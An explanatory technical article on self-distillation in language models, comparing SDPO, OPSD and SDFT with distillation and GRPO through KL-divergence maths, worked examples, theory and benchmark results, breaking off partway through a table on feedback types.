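# Self-distillation in language models: how a model trains on its own better-informed predictions, what it gains and what the risks are

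## Background on distillation and on models that teach themselves

Self-distillation trains a language model on its own predictions. The model predicts the same text twice, once given only a question and once given the question plus extra information, such as an error message or a worked solution. Training moves the first set of predictions towards the second, so that the model behaves more as it would with the extra information, even when it doesn't have it. Since January 2026, researchers have studied the technique as a way to improve models' reasoning when there is no stronger model to copy.

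When a program fails, coding sites such as LeetCode return a short report. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) built a training environment that does the same in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. One report includes the error message "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero", the line number and the input that caused the crash. With such a report in its prompt, a model can often find the mistake in code it has just written.

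A smaller example from the same paper makes this visible in numbers. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It wrote `list(range(1, n + 1))`. They then put the remark "Don't include n" into the prompt and had the model score its old answer again, piece by piece, without writing anything new. Most of the answer kept roughly the probability it had before. The code that sets the end of the range lost probability, although nobody had shown the model a corrected version. Training uses that drop: it makes the model less likely to write the same code next time, before any remark arrives. (Read literally, the first answer was right and the remark changed the task. The training step works the same way in either case, and pushes the model towards whatever the added text implies.)

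### Next-token probabilities and KL divergence

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In symbols, the model computes p(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁), the probability of the n-th token given the prompt x and the tokens already written.

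Anything in the prompt can change a model's predictions. In *in-context learning*, a model does a task better because its prompt contains examples, instructions or corrections, while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested a seven-billion-parameter model on choosing the right software tool for a request. It succeeded on 42% of requests without a demonstration, and on all of them when the prompt included a demonstration answer to the same request. The gain disappears when the demonstration is removed, and self-distillation is an attempt to preserve that gain.

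That takes a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) · log [P(c) / Q(c)]

The sum runs over all tokens c. Swapping P and Q changes the result, so there are two versions. If P is the distribution of the teacher (the model that sets the target) and Q is that of the student (the model in training), KL(P‖Q) is the *forward* KL, which averages over the teacher's probabilities. KL(Q‖P) is the *reverse* KL, which averages over the student's.

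If the teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the forward KL is 1.61 and the reverse KL is 0.64, using natural logarithms. As the student's second probability approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse KL never exceeds about 0.69. Forward KL therefore heavily penalises a student that gives very low probability to a token the teacher rates as likely. If the teacher's and student's probabilities are swapped, the two KL values swap as well, so reverse KL gives the larger penalty when the student puts substantial probability on a token to which the teacher gives almost none.

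The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a teacher whose distribution has two peaks and a student whose distribution can have only one. Forward KL produces a wide student distribution that covers both peaks and the gap between them, while reverse KL produces a narrow one that covers a single peak. In self-distillation, the student is the same network as the teacher but lacks the teacher's extra information, so it usually cannot match the teacher exactly either.

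### Distillation from a larger model

Distillation began as a way to compress a large model into a small one. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described it in 2015. The small model, called the student, learns to match the full set of probabilities that the large model, called the teacher, assigns to the possible answers. These probabilities carry more information than the right answer alone because they also rank the alternatives.

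Training a student model to write text requires choosing whose text to train it on. In *off-policy* training, the text comes from another source, typically the teacher, so the student learns to continue only text from that source. In use, it continues its own text, and an early mistake may leave it with text unlike any it was trained on. Song and Zheng cite an older result from imitation learning about how these errors can accumulate. If the student errs at a small rate ε on the expert's own path, its total error over T steps can grow as εT² in the worst case, which means that doubling the length of an answer can quadruple the total error.

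*On-policy* training uses text that the student wrote. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), small students wrote the answers and a separate, larger teacher supplied its probabilities at every token. The teacher had about three billion parameters, and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. The students improved over their starting point by 2.1 times as much as with standard distillation in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic reasoning. Moving from forward to reverse KL made their outputs less varied, as the picture with the two peaks would suggest.

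*On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), a post for the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains the method's appeal with a chess analogy. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning is like playing alone and hearing only who won. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of your own moves. However, the teacher model has to be better than the student, so a laboratory that wants to surpass the best existing model has no suitable teacher.

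### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning does not require a teacher model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The program may compare a final number with the known result or run the model's code against tests. Each complete answer sampled from the model is called a *rollout*.

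The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It samples a group of G rollouts on the same question and gives each an *advantage*, which says how far to push its probability up or down:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁…r_G)) / std(r₁…r_G)

Here rᵢ is the score of rollout i, usually 1 or 0, and std is the standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean is 0.25, and each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if a solution has a page of good reasoning but fails because of an error in its last line, training makes the good reasoning less likely too.

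If all eight rollouts fail, every score equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the model does not change. The same happens if all eight pass. When all eight pass, only computing time is wasted, but the questions on which every rollout fails are the ones the model most needs to learn from. The problem is common. When Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, trained a small model with GRPO on mathematics, within 100 steps more than half of its batches had no spread in their scores.

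Extra information in the prompt offers a way around this. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overview of self-distillation and privileged information distillation* that even a little of it can let a model succeed at a task it otherwise always fails. An error message also provides information about a failed program, even when every other attempt has failed.

### Earlier methods

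The idea of giving a learner extra help only during training is older than language models. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, developed it for classifiers. Vapnik had first called it learning with hidden information, and the extra information was later called *privileged* information. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, a set of slides on the paper, gives a medical example. A classifier has to predict the outcome of a treatment after a year from a patient's current symptoms. The training records also show how the symptoms developed over the first three months, which a doctor can't know when making the prediction. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, connected this work to Hinton's work on distillation, since in both a learner draws on a teacher that is unavailable after training.

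A language model can itself turn help, such as the right answer to a question, into text to train on. In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from questions with known answers and a few worked examples. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and they kept only the reasoning that led to the right answer. When it failed a question, they gave it the right answer as a hint and asked it to reason again. They then removed the hints, trained the model on all the reasoning they had kept, as though it had needed no help, and repeated the loop. Without the hints, progress eventually stalled because questions the model could not solve added no training data.

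With STaR, a six-billion-parameter model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The same model scored 60.0% when trained on the answers alone, and a fine-tuned model thirty times as large scored 73.0%. However, STaR judges a chain of reasoning only by its final answer, so it discards sound steps that lead to a wrong answer and keeps lucky guesses. *EpiCaR* (2026) adds that STaR often has "a high calibration cost", meaning that the trained model's confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right.

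*Context distillation* dropped the check on answers. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022), which credits earlier versions to Askell and colleagues and to Choi and colleagues, used one model with two prompts. The teacher's prompt contained detailed instructions and examples, while the student's contained little beyond the task. The teacher wrote answers, and the student learned to give the same answers from the shorter prompt. On ten language tasks, the student's score for overlap with reference texts rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. In a second experiment, a small model learned to add eight-digit numbers without writing out the steps. Its accuracy rose from 0 to 95%, compared with 93% for the teacher, which did write them out.

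Snell and colleagues think the teacher's performance is generally an upper bound on the student's, and the two points in the addition test are only weak evidence against this. They also mention a recursive variant from Choi and colleagues, in which the trained student becomes the teacher for the next round, so the upper bound can change.

### The three papers of January 2026

In context distillation the teacher wrote the training text, so the method was off-policy. Three papers that appeared in January 2026 kept the single model with two prompts but let the student do the writing. The *self-teacher*, which is the same model or an earlier or averaged copy of it, only supplies its probabilities for the student's tokens. The papers differ mainly in the *privileged context*, the information that the self-teacher gets and the student does not:

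- In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from Hübotter and colleagues, it is feedback on the rollout or another rollout that succeeded.
- In On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), from Zhao and colleagues, it is a reference solution.
- In Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), from Shenfeld and colleagues, it is a demonstration of a good response.

Shenfeld and colleagues call the other two papers concurrent and independent, although Shenfeld and Hübotter each worked on both SDPO and SDFT. The combination was not wholly new. Zhao and colleagues point to in-context editing, a 2025 method that had already trained a model on its own text in this way to change its stored facts. The January papers newly applied the combination to skills and reasoning, with privileged context chosen separately for each question.

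| Method | Who writes the training text | Signal | Source of the extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical distillation | A teacher or a fixed dataset | Probabilities at every token | A larger model |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Probabilities at every token | A larger model |
| GRPO | The student | One score per rollout | A checking program |
| STaR | The model, sometimes with a hint | Keep or discard the whole text | Known answers |
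| Context distillation | The model with the longer prompt | Probabilities at every token | Instructions and examples |
| SDPO, OPSD, SDFT | The student | Probabilities at every token | Feedback, solutions or demonstrations |

### Thinking mode, avg@k and pass@k

Some models, such as Qwen3, have a *thinking mode* that can be turned on or off. When it is on, the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, with many words like "wait" and "hmm" that express doubt or introduce a check. When it is off, the model answers directly. The same weights can therefore produce very different text and scores in the two modes. Training and testing can use different modes. For example, Zhao and colleagues had the student write with thinking mode off during training, then tested it with the mode on.

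Because a model draws its tokens at random, researchers sample several answers to each problem. *Avg@k* is the mean accuracy over k sampled answers; Zhao and colleagues report avg@12, and Hübotter and colleagues mostly avg@16. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that at least one of k answers solves. For example, one model might always solve five problems out of ten and never the others, while another solves each of the ten half the time. Both have an average accuracy of 50%, but at k = 8 the first has a pass@k of 50% and the second more than 99%. If training made the second model solve all ten every time, its average would double but its pass@8 would barely change. A rise in avg@k can thus mean that a model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, and pass@k is needed to tell whether it can solve new ones.

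### Where the information comes from

The "self" in self-distillation refers to the teacher's weights. The privileged context can come from anywhere, and how much a model has taught itself depends on the context's source.

The teacher's extra information often comes from an outside answer or test. OPSD needs a reference solution for every problem, and a stronger language model wrote the reasoning traces in the dataset that Zhao and colleagues used. The student still learns from a stronger model's work, although no stronger model runs during training. In SDPO, the solution in the prompt is one of the student's own rollouts, but a test determines which one.

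People and judges can supply feedback where no test exists. The judge is often another model. For example, *MulFeRL* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to provide the feedback when it ran SDPO for comparison. A judge can be wrong, and one more capable than the student partly reintroduces the outside teacher that self-distillation was meant to replace.

The remaining source of training signal is the model's own votes and critiques. A program can sample many answers to a question and treat the most common one as correct, or the model can review its own work and use the review as privileged context. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (2026) belongs in this category, as does GATES, which draws its signal from agreement among several sampled chains of reasoning, according to *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026). SD-Zero, also covered in the overview, uses outside feedback as well.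 A single model writes an answer, receives an external mark for whether it was right, and then revises it.

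## The training step and what it optimises

SDPO, OPSD and SDFT give the self-teacher different information, but they share one training step. In SDPO it runs like this:

1. The student receives a question and writes a rollout.
2. A program runs or marks the rollout. The result determines the privileged context.
3. The same model receives the question, the context and the finished rollout, and computes next-token probabilities at every position. It writes nothing new.
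4. An optimiser adjusts the weights so that the model's probabilities without the context move towards the ones it has just computed with it.

Step 3 is quick because a model can score every position of a finished text in parallel. Writing the rollouts takes longer because the model must generate them one token at a time. Shenfeld and colleagues report that SDFT took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations, which needs no rollouts.

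In SDPO, the self-teacher's prompt includes another rollout on the same question as a correct solution if one passed, or the error report if none did. Next comes an instruction to solve the original question correctly, followed by the student's rollout as though it were the reply. If the student's rollout itself passed, its own text is used as the correct solution, so the self-teacher is scoring text it can already see and will usually rate it highly.

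OPSD prompts the model to solve the problem with its own approach after understanding the reference solution, and SDFT prompts it to give a response of its own. Shenfeld and colleagues found this wording enough to stop the model from repeating the demonstration word for word. A self-teacher that only copied the demonstration would assign low probability to every token where the student had phrased something differently.

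### The loss and its gradient

Hübotter and colleagues write the SDPO loss for one rollout y on a question x, with feedback f, as

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ stopgrad[ π_θ(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ] )

Here π_θ is the model with weights θ, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the rollout before position t. Both sides use the same weights, but only the right-hand side includes f. The *stop-gradient* makes the right-hand side a fixed target for the optimiser. Without it, the optimiser could also reduce the loss by making the self-teacher's predictions independent of the feedback.

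Write pₜ(v) for the student's probability of token v at position t, and qₜ(v) for the self-teacher's. The gradient of the loss, averaged over rollouts, is then

∇L = − Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · Aₜ(v) · ∇log pₜ(v), where Aₜ(v) = log[ qₜ(v) / pₜ(v) ]

The student's probability appears twice in the loss, as a weight and inside the logarithm. Differentiating the logarithm gives the sum of ∇pₜ(v) over all tokens, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The gradient therefore comes only from differentiating the weight.

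This has the form of a *policy gradient*, the kind of update GRPO uses, in which each token's log-probability rises or falls in proportion to its advantage. The advantage here is the log-ratio Aₜ(v), which is positive if the context makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. Hübotter and colleagues could therefore take an existing reinforcement learning program and replace its advantages with these.

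GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole rollout, while SDPO computes separate advantages at each position, for the token the student wrote and for others it could have written. So when a rollout fails because of its last line, the student can keep most of the earlier reasoning. With SDPO, the student can also learn from an error message when every rollout on a question fails, but if the environment returns only a zero, there is nothing to add to the self-teacher's prompt.

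Shenfeld and colleagues interpret the same quantity as a reward. The sum of the advantages over a rollout is the log of how many times more likely the whole text is with the context than without it, and training raises this sum. No term in the sum measures whether the answer is correct. In SDPO, a program's check of the answer affects training only by changing what goes into the prompt, and OPSD and SDFT don't check whether the student's rollouts are correct.

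The gradient also ignores how an early token affects everything the student writes later, because it treats the text before each position as given. The complete gradient has an extra term for this effect. Hübotter and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues each tried including the term, and neither group found a measurable gain. But omitting it can matter in principle. Song and Zheng describe a constructed case in which the gradient without the term gives no credit to an early decision whose effects appear only later.

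### A worked example

In the background section, Qwen3-8B wrote `range(1, n + 1)` and then received the remark "Don't include n". Suppose, with invented numbers, that three tokens can follow `n`. The student gives `+` a probability of 0.6, the closing bracket 0.3 and `-` 0.1. With the remark in its prompt, the model gives `+` 0.2, the closing bracket 0.7 and `-` 0.1.

The advantages are log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10, log(0.7/0.3) = +0.85 and log(0.1/0.1) = 0. The reverse KL is the negative of their average, weighted by the student's probabilities: 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.405 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms).

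A model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Training changes the probabilities by changing the logits. A gradient step on the reverse KL changes the logit of token v in proportion to p(v) · [A(v) + KL].

| Next token | Student | Self-teacher | Advantage | Logit change, reverse KL | Logit change, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
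| `+` | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| `)` | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.85 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| `-` | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.04 | 0 |

The logit for `+` falls and the logit for the bracket rises, as they should. The logit for `-` also rises slightly, even though the student and self-teacher give it the same probability, because its advantage of zero is above the average of −0.405. If the logits could move freely, one step of size 1 would take the student to about (0.42, 0.47, 0.11) and cut the reverse KL from 0.405 to 0.14. Later steps would bring the probability of `-` back to 0.1. In a real model, all positions share the same weights, so the logits can't move this independently.

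For forward KL, the logit change is the teacher's probability minus the student's. The two columns are similar here, but they differ greatly when the student almost never picks the token that the teacher prefers. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.0001 and the teacher gives it 0.7, the forward-KL step raises its logit by 0.70 and the reverse-KL step by 0.001. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) shows algebraically that under forward KL, the push towards the teacher's token does not vanish as the student's probability for it goes to zero. Forward KL is therefore better at introducing output that the student would hardly ever have written, whether that output is good or bad.

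The loss can also be computed from only the token the student drew, which takes less memory than using the full vocabulary. If the student drew `+`, the update lowers that logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, regardless of the probabilities the self-teacher assigns them. These updates average out to the column in the table only over many draws. Zhao and colleagues compared the two versions on Qwen3-4B. With the full vocabulary, pass@8 was 84.1% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 60.0% on HMMT 2025, against 82.1% and 57.3% with sampled tokens only.

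### Keeping the target steady

Because the self-teacher uses the student's weights, each update to the student also changes the target. Shenfeld and colleagues tried three ways of handling this. When the current student served as its own teacher, random fluctuations fed back into the target and training diverged. A teacher frozen at the start was stable but did worse, since it never gained from what the student had learned. An *exponential moving average* (EMA) did best. After every step it updates the teacher's weights φ by

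φ ← αθ + (1 − α)φ

With α = 0.01, the teacher takes about 69 steps to cover half the distance to a student that has stopped changing. SDPO also uses an EMA. Hübotter and colleagues describe an alternative teacher that averages the log-probabilities of the initial and current models. This avoids storing a second set of moving weights but needs an extra scoring pass. Zhao and colleagues found that freezing the teacher helped to stabilise OPSD, and kept it frozen throughout.

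An averaged teacher can amplify only behaviour that the context already brings out. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) tested this with an arithmetic task that required answers in base 9, where the student trained on text the teacher wrote. When the teacher saw only the final answer, both teacher and student did fewer than 4% of their calculations in base 9 at every averaging rate. Letting the teacher follow the student no longer helped on this task, though it still helped in chemistry.

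The full loss also takes a lot of memory, because it needs two probabilities at every position for each token in the vocabulary, which can contain more than 100,000 tokens. To reduce this, SDPO keeps only the student's K most likely tokens, with K = 20 or 100, and pools the rest into a single "tail" entry. This loses little when the student and self-teacher give high probability to the same tokens. However, if the self-teacher gives high probability to a token outside the student's top K, the loss can only raise the total probability of the tail, without singling out that token.

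*Clipping* limits how much any one term can contribute to the loss. Zhao and colleagues cap each vocabulary entry's contribution because they found that a few words of style, such as the connectives between steps of reasoning, had much larger divergences than mathematical tokens and dominated the training signal. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives this clipped loss with a ceiling of 0.05. Above the ceiling a term is constant, so it has no gradient. In the worked example, the term for the closing bracket is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.59, so clipping would remove the gradient that raises the bracket's probability. The experiments on OPSD address whether clipping helps in practice. SDPO instead caps the correction for rollouts that a slightly different version of the model produced and, in its experiments on single hard questions, also caps the advantages.

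### How the three methods differ

| | SDPO | OPSD | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged context | A rollout that passed, or else feedback on the student's own | A reference solution from the dataset | A demonstration of a good response |
| Divergence | Reverse KL for code, Jensen–Shannon for science and tool use | Forward KL | Reverse KL in the derivation, forward KL in practice |
| Teacher's weights | Moving average, α = 0.01 or 0.05 | Frozen at the start | Moving average, α from 0.01 to 0.05 |
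| Tokens compared | Student's top 20 or 100, plus the tail | Whole vocabulary, with clipping | Whole vocabulary |
| Rollouts per question | 8, or 16 on single hard questions | 1 | 1 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the student and teacher with a mixture of the two, which keeps extreme probability ratios from dominating. OPSD turns thinking mode on for the self-teacher and off for the student, so the two roles differ in more than access to the reference solution.

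There is little evidence on which divergence is best. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with each and tested it on AIME 2025, where it had started at 36.7%. After 50 steps it scored 43.9% with forward KL, 37.5% with reverse KL and 36.9% with Jensen–Shannon. The comparison covered only one small model and 30 problems, and all three runs used the same clipping rule, which cuts different terms in each loss. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* found a much smaller difference. Switching to forward KL changed scores on the new task by about one point at most when the context was a final answer and the teacher was either frozen or updated at the best averaging rate.

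Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method with reverse KL and then used forward KL because it worked better. The theory below covers both, but only for an ideal teacher.

### When the self-teacher is the right target

Policy gradient methods such as GRPO aim at higher expected reward. Self-distillation aims at the self-teacher, so it needs some reason to think that moving towards the self-teacher also raises the reward. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) state the condition precisely in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*. Let R(y) be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and define the *optimal teacher* as

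π*(y) = π_θ(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The optimal teacher multiplies the student's probability for every right answer by the same factor, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. A smaller β makes the factor larger. If the student is right 20% of the time, the optimal teacher is right 40% of the time at β = 1 and 93% at β = 0.25. The optimal teacher is the policy with the highest expected reward after subtracting β times its KL divergence from the student.

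The theorem applies to training on a single question. If the self-teacher equals π*, three methods change the weights in the same direction and differ only in the size of the step: the policy gradient on R, fine-tuning on answers sampled from π*, and distillation towards π* with reverse KL.

The proof relies on the fact that ∇log π_θ(y) averages to zero over the student's own answers, so any constant multiple of it also averages to zero. The policy gradient, g, is the average of R(y) · ∇log π_θ(y).

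- For reverse KL, the gradient is the average of log[π_θ(y)/π*(y)] · ∇log π_θ(y). By the definition of π*, the logarithm equals log Z − R(y)/β. The constant log Z drops out and leaves −g/β.
- Fine-tuning on the optimal teacher's answers has the same gradient as forward KL. It amounts to weighting the student's own answers by exp(R(y)/β)/Z. Because R is 0 or 1, exp(R/β) equals 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)R. The constant 1 drops out and leaves −(e^(1/β) − 1)g/Z.

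Both gradients are negative multiples of g, so gradient descent on either loss moves in the direction of g. With many questions, reverse KL keeps this shared direction because 1/β is the same for every question. Forward KL divides each question's contribution by its own Z, which gives more weight to the questions the student usually fails. The theorem uses the complete gradient over whole answers, whereas SDPO and SDFT in practice use the per-token gradient that ignores later text.

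The assumption most likely to fail is that the self-teacher, which sees a demonstration, behaves approximately like π*, the best policy near the current one. Shenfeld and colleagues call this the *in-context assumption*. As evidence, they report that the self-teacher scored perfectly on the tool-use task and that the 50 chains of reasoning they read from it were valid. They also measured a KL divergence of 0.68 nats between the self-teacher and the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The self-teacher is therefore closer to the original model than the fine-tuned model is, but this comparison doesn't show how close the best policy would be. Tool use with the answer in the prompt is also an easy case for the assumption.

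An optimal teacher's log-ratio on a token depends only on how the token changes the student's chance of eventually being right. With β = 1, a token that cuts this chance from 50% to 10% gets an advantage of −0.46. A token that leaves the chance unchanged gets zero, however unusual its wording. A real self-teacher with a reference solution in its prompt also responds to wording, notation and the order of steps, so its advantages mix useful corrections with differences in style. Zhao and colleagues found large divergences on stylistic words, which suggests that this happens, although some of those words, such as "wait", may well affect the chance of success.

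Song and Zheng report a construction in which the self-teacher has a higher expected reward than the student, but a training step towards it lowers the student's expected reward. To see how this can happen, suppose a question has two right answers and one wrong one. The student gives the right answers probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01, and the wrong one 0.50. The teacher gives them 0.01, 0.60 and 0.39, so it is right 61% of the time and the student 50%. The first reverse-KL step sharply lowers the probability of the student's usual right answer. It barely raises that of the teacher's preferred answer, which the student almost never writes, so most of the lost probability goes to the wrong answer. Many more steps towards a fixed teacher would correct this, but a short training run might end too soon.

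The assumption isn't strictly necessary for learning, either. Hübotter and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 19 hard programming questions. On 15 of them, the self-teacher's measured accuracy at the first step was zero, but training still found solutions, including one to a question that the original model had failed 2,750 times. A self-teacher that can't solve a problem may still detect a mistake in an attempt at it. Adhinarta and colleagues measured how well the actual gradients align with the policy gradient and found the alignment weak.

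### What a student can learn without the context

Self-distillation has a further limit even when the teacher is perfect, because the teacher's predictions depend on information that the student will never have. Suppose the same question can come with different contexts c, each producing a different teacher distribution q_c. The student has to use a single distribution p for all of them.

With forward KL, the best choice is the plain average q̄ of the teachers. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) derives this from an identity:

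average over c of KL(q_c ‖ p) = I + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

The term I is the *mutual information* between the next token and the context, which measures how much knowing the context helps predict the teacher's choice. The student can reduce the second term to zero but cannot change I. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the same result and adds that the averaged distribution is at least as spread out as the teachers are on average.

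Reverse KL leads to a different compromise, the *geometric mean* of the teachers' predictions. For two equally likely contexts, the student's probability for each token is the square root of the product of the two teachers' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all tokens add up to one.

Suppose two equally weighted teachers give a pair of tokens probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.5). Forward KL trains the student towards their arithmetic mean, (0.745, 0.255). Reverse KL trains it towards their geometric mean, which is (0.704, 0.071) before rescaling and (0.909, 0.091) after. The lowest average loss the student can reach is 0.19 nats under forward KL and 0.26 nats under reverse KL. The second token gets only 9% under reverse KL because one teacher gives it 1%, and a very low probability from either teacher sharply lowers the geometric mean.

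This result holds at each token position separately, which fits the per-token losses above. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the geometric mean still applies to whole answers, but each token's score needs an extra factor to account for everything that could follow it. Researchers can also combine teachers deliberately. *AVSD* (2026) shows the model several kinds of privileged context for the same question and treats how to pool the resulting predictions as a design choice.

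Averaging keeps whatever the teachers have in common, including sound reasoning that doesn't depend on the particular context, but also shared habits. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their students sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." even when they had been given no text. The self-teacher always had a text or an example to refer to, so averaging kept these phrases. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly removed them.

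In the worst case, training with forward KL teaches the student nothing, even if the self-teacher always answers correctly. *PAST* (2026) constructs a task in which an answer is a string of T bits and counts as correct if all the bits are equal. The student picks each bit at random with equal probability, so with ten bits it succeeds about once in 500 tries. The self-teacher is given the last bit of the student's rollout and repeats it at every position, so its own answers always succeed. But that last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the student's earlier bits don't help predict it. Averaged over both possibilities, the teacher's prediction for each bit is therefore 50/50, the same as the student's, so forward KL produces no update.

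The leftover loss I is a poor guide to whether this has happened. In the coin example it is log 2, or 0.69 nats, per token. It is also 0.69 nats at the first step of a mathematics problem with two valid first steps, if half the reference solutions use each one and the self-teacher follows its reference exactly. But in the mathematics problem the average is an excellent target, because it splits the probability between two steps that both work and gives none to steps that don't. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* makes the general point that a positive leftover loss need not harm the student, and that a leftover loss of zero can mean every context produced the same useless target.

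Robotics researchers met this problem earlier, when they trained robots to imitate controllers with extra sensors, and called it the *imitation gap*. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) draws a practical rule from that work: privileged information is safe when the student could work it out from what it will see in use, and harmful when the student would have to presuppose it. An error message about a division by zero is fairly safe by this rule, because a careful reader of the code could have predicted it, but a final answer that the student cannot derive is harmful.

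### Memorising the context

The averaging argument assumes that the same question appears with many different contexts. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) states this assumption explicitly, reasoning that most questions have several valid solutions, and concludes that OPSD's objective is ill-posed because the student can never match its teacher. But a training set like OPSD's pairs each question with one reference solution, so the question determines the context, and a large enough model can match the self-teacher by memorising each question's solution.

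Suppose the student has reached the average from the earlier example, (0.745, 0.255). Under forward KL, the teacher at (0.99, 0.01) pulls the student's first probability up with a force of 0.245, and the teacher at (0.5, 0.5) pulls it down equally hard. If both contexts keep appearing with the question, the pulls cancel and the student stays at the average. If only the first context appears, the student's first probability rises to 0.99, and the student behaves on that question as though it had been given the solution.

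*DemoPSD* (2026), building on *Self-Distilled RLVR*, describes how this would change over a training run. At first, the pull towards the average teacher dominates and scores rise quickly. As the student nears that average, most of the remaining pull is specific to each solution, and the student increasingly memorises links between questions and their answers. Both papers call this *privileged information leakage*.

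SDPO is less likely to make the student memorise the wording of a particular solution, because its context is often a newly sampled rollout that changes from one step to the next. But successful rollouts on the same question usually share a final answer, which remains in the training signal as the differences in wording average out. For a multiple-choice chemistry question, that answer is a single letter. A student that has memorised the letter can reach the same loss on the training questions as one that has learned the chemistry, so they have to be tested on questions neither has seen to tell them apart.

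## Self-distillation compared with reinforcement learning, and the tests on unseen problems

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO on programming, science and tool use, and SDPO did better in most comparisons. Whether these results show better reasoning depends on the test questions. The science and tool-use questions were new to the model, but the programming questions were the training problems with more test cases added. When Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the programming experiment on new test problems in October 2026, SDPO's gain disappeared.

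### The programming trial

LiveCodeBench is a collection of problems from programming contests. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on the 131 problems released between February and May 2025, known as version 6. Each problem has a set of tests that a correct program must pass. During training, the model's programs ran against a random half of the tests, and the final score used all of them.

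The model started at 27.9%. After 80 steps, it scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, averaged over three runs. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many rollouts, and its lead was largest on problems rated medium or hard. The GRPO baseline was strong and included several recent fixes to the algorithm. Two other RLVR algorithms, GSPO and CISPO, scored 40.1% and 41.2%, no better than GRPO.

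The paper also compares these scores with the public leaderboard, where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 39.7%. The comparison is unfair to the larger models because Qwen3-8B, at 32 problems per step, had trained on each of the 131 problems about twenty times before the final test.

SDPO uses more information about each failure than GRPO does and, unlike GRPO, gives each token its own advantage. To separate the two effects, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each rollout, so that every token got the same value, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the extra information helps even without token-level credit. Giving the most likely token at each position its own advantage worked better, and doing this for the 100 most likely tokens worked best.

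Having the student write the answers also mattered. Training the student on successful answers written by the initial self-teacher instead brought it to 42.7%, about six points below SDPO, even though this approach needed twice as many generations.

SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size. It was slight on the smallest Qwen3 models and clear at eight billion parameters. In the older Qwen2.5 family, SDPO did worse than GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters and better at seven billion. Hübotter and colleagues attribute this to larger models' stronger in-context learning, since a model that makes poor use of an error message in its prompt is a poor self-teacher.

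### Which feedback helps

On programming problems, the self-teacher normally receives a successful rollout if there is one, and an error report if there isn't. Hübotter and colleagues varied what it receives and measured how often the self-teacher could solve the problems before training and how well the student did after 60 training steps.

| What the self-teacher could see | Self-teacher before training | Student after training |
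|---|---|---|
| Error report | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Successful rollout | 42.4% | 42.6% |
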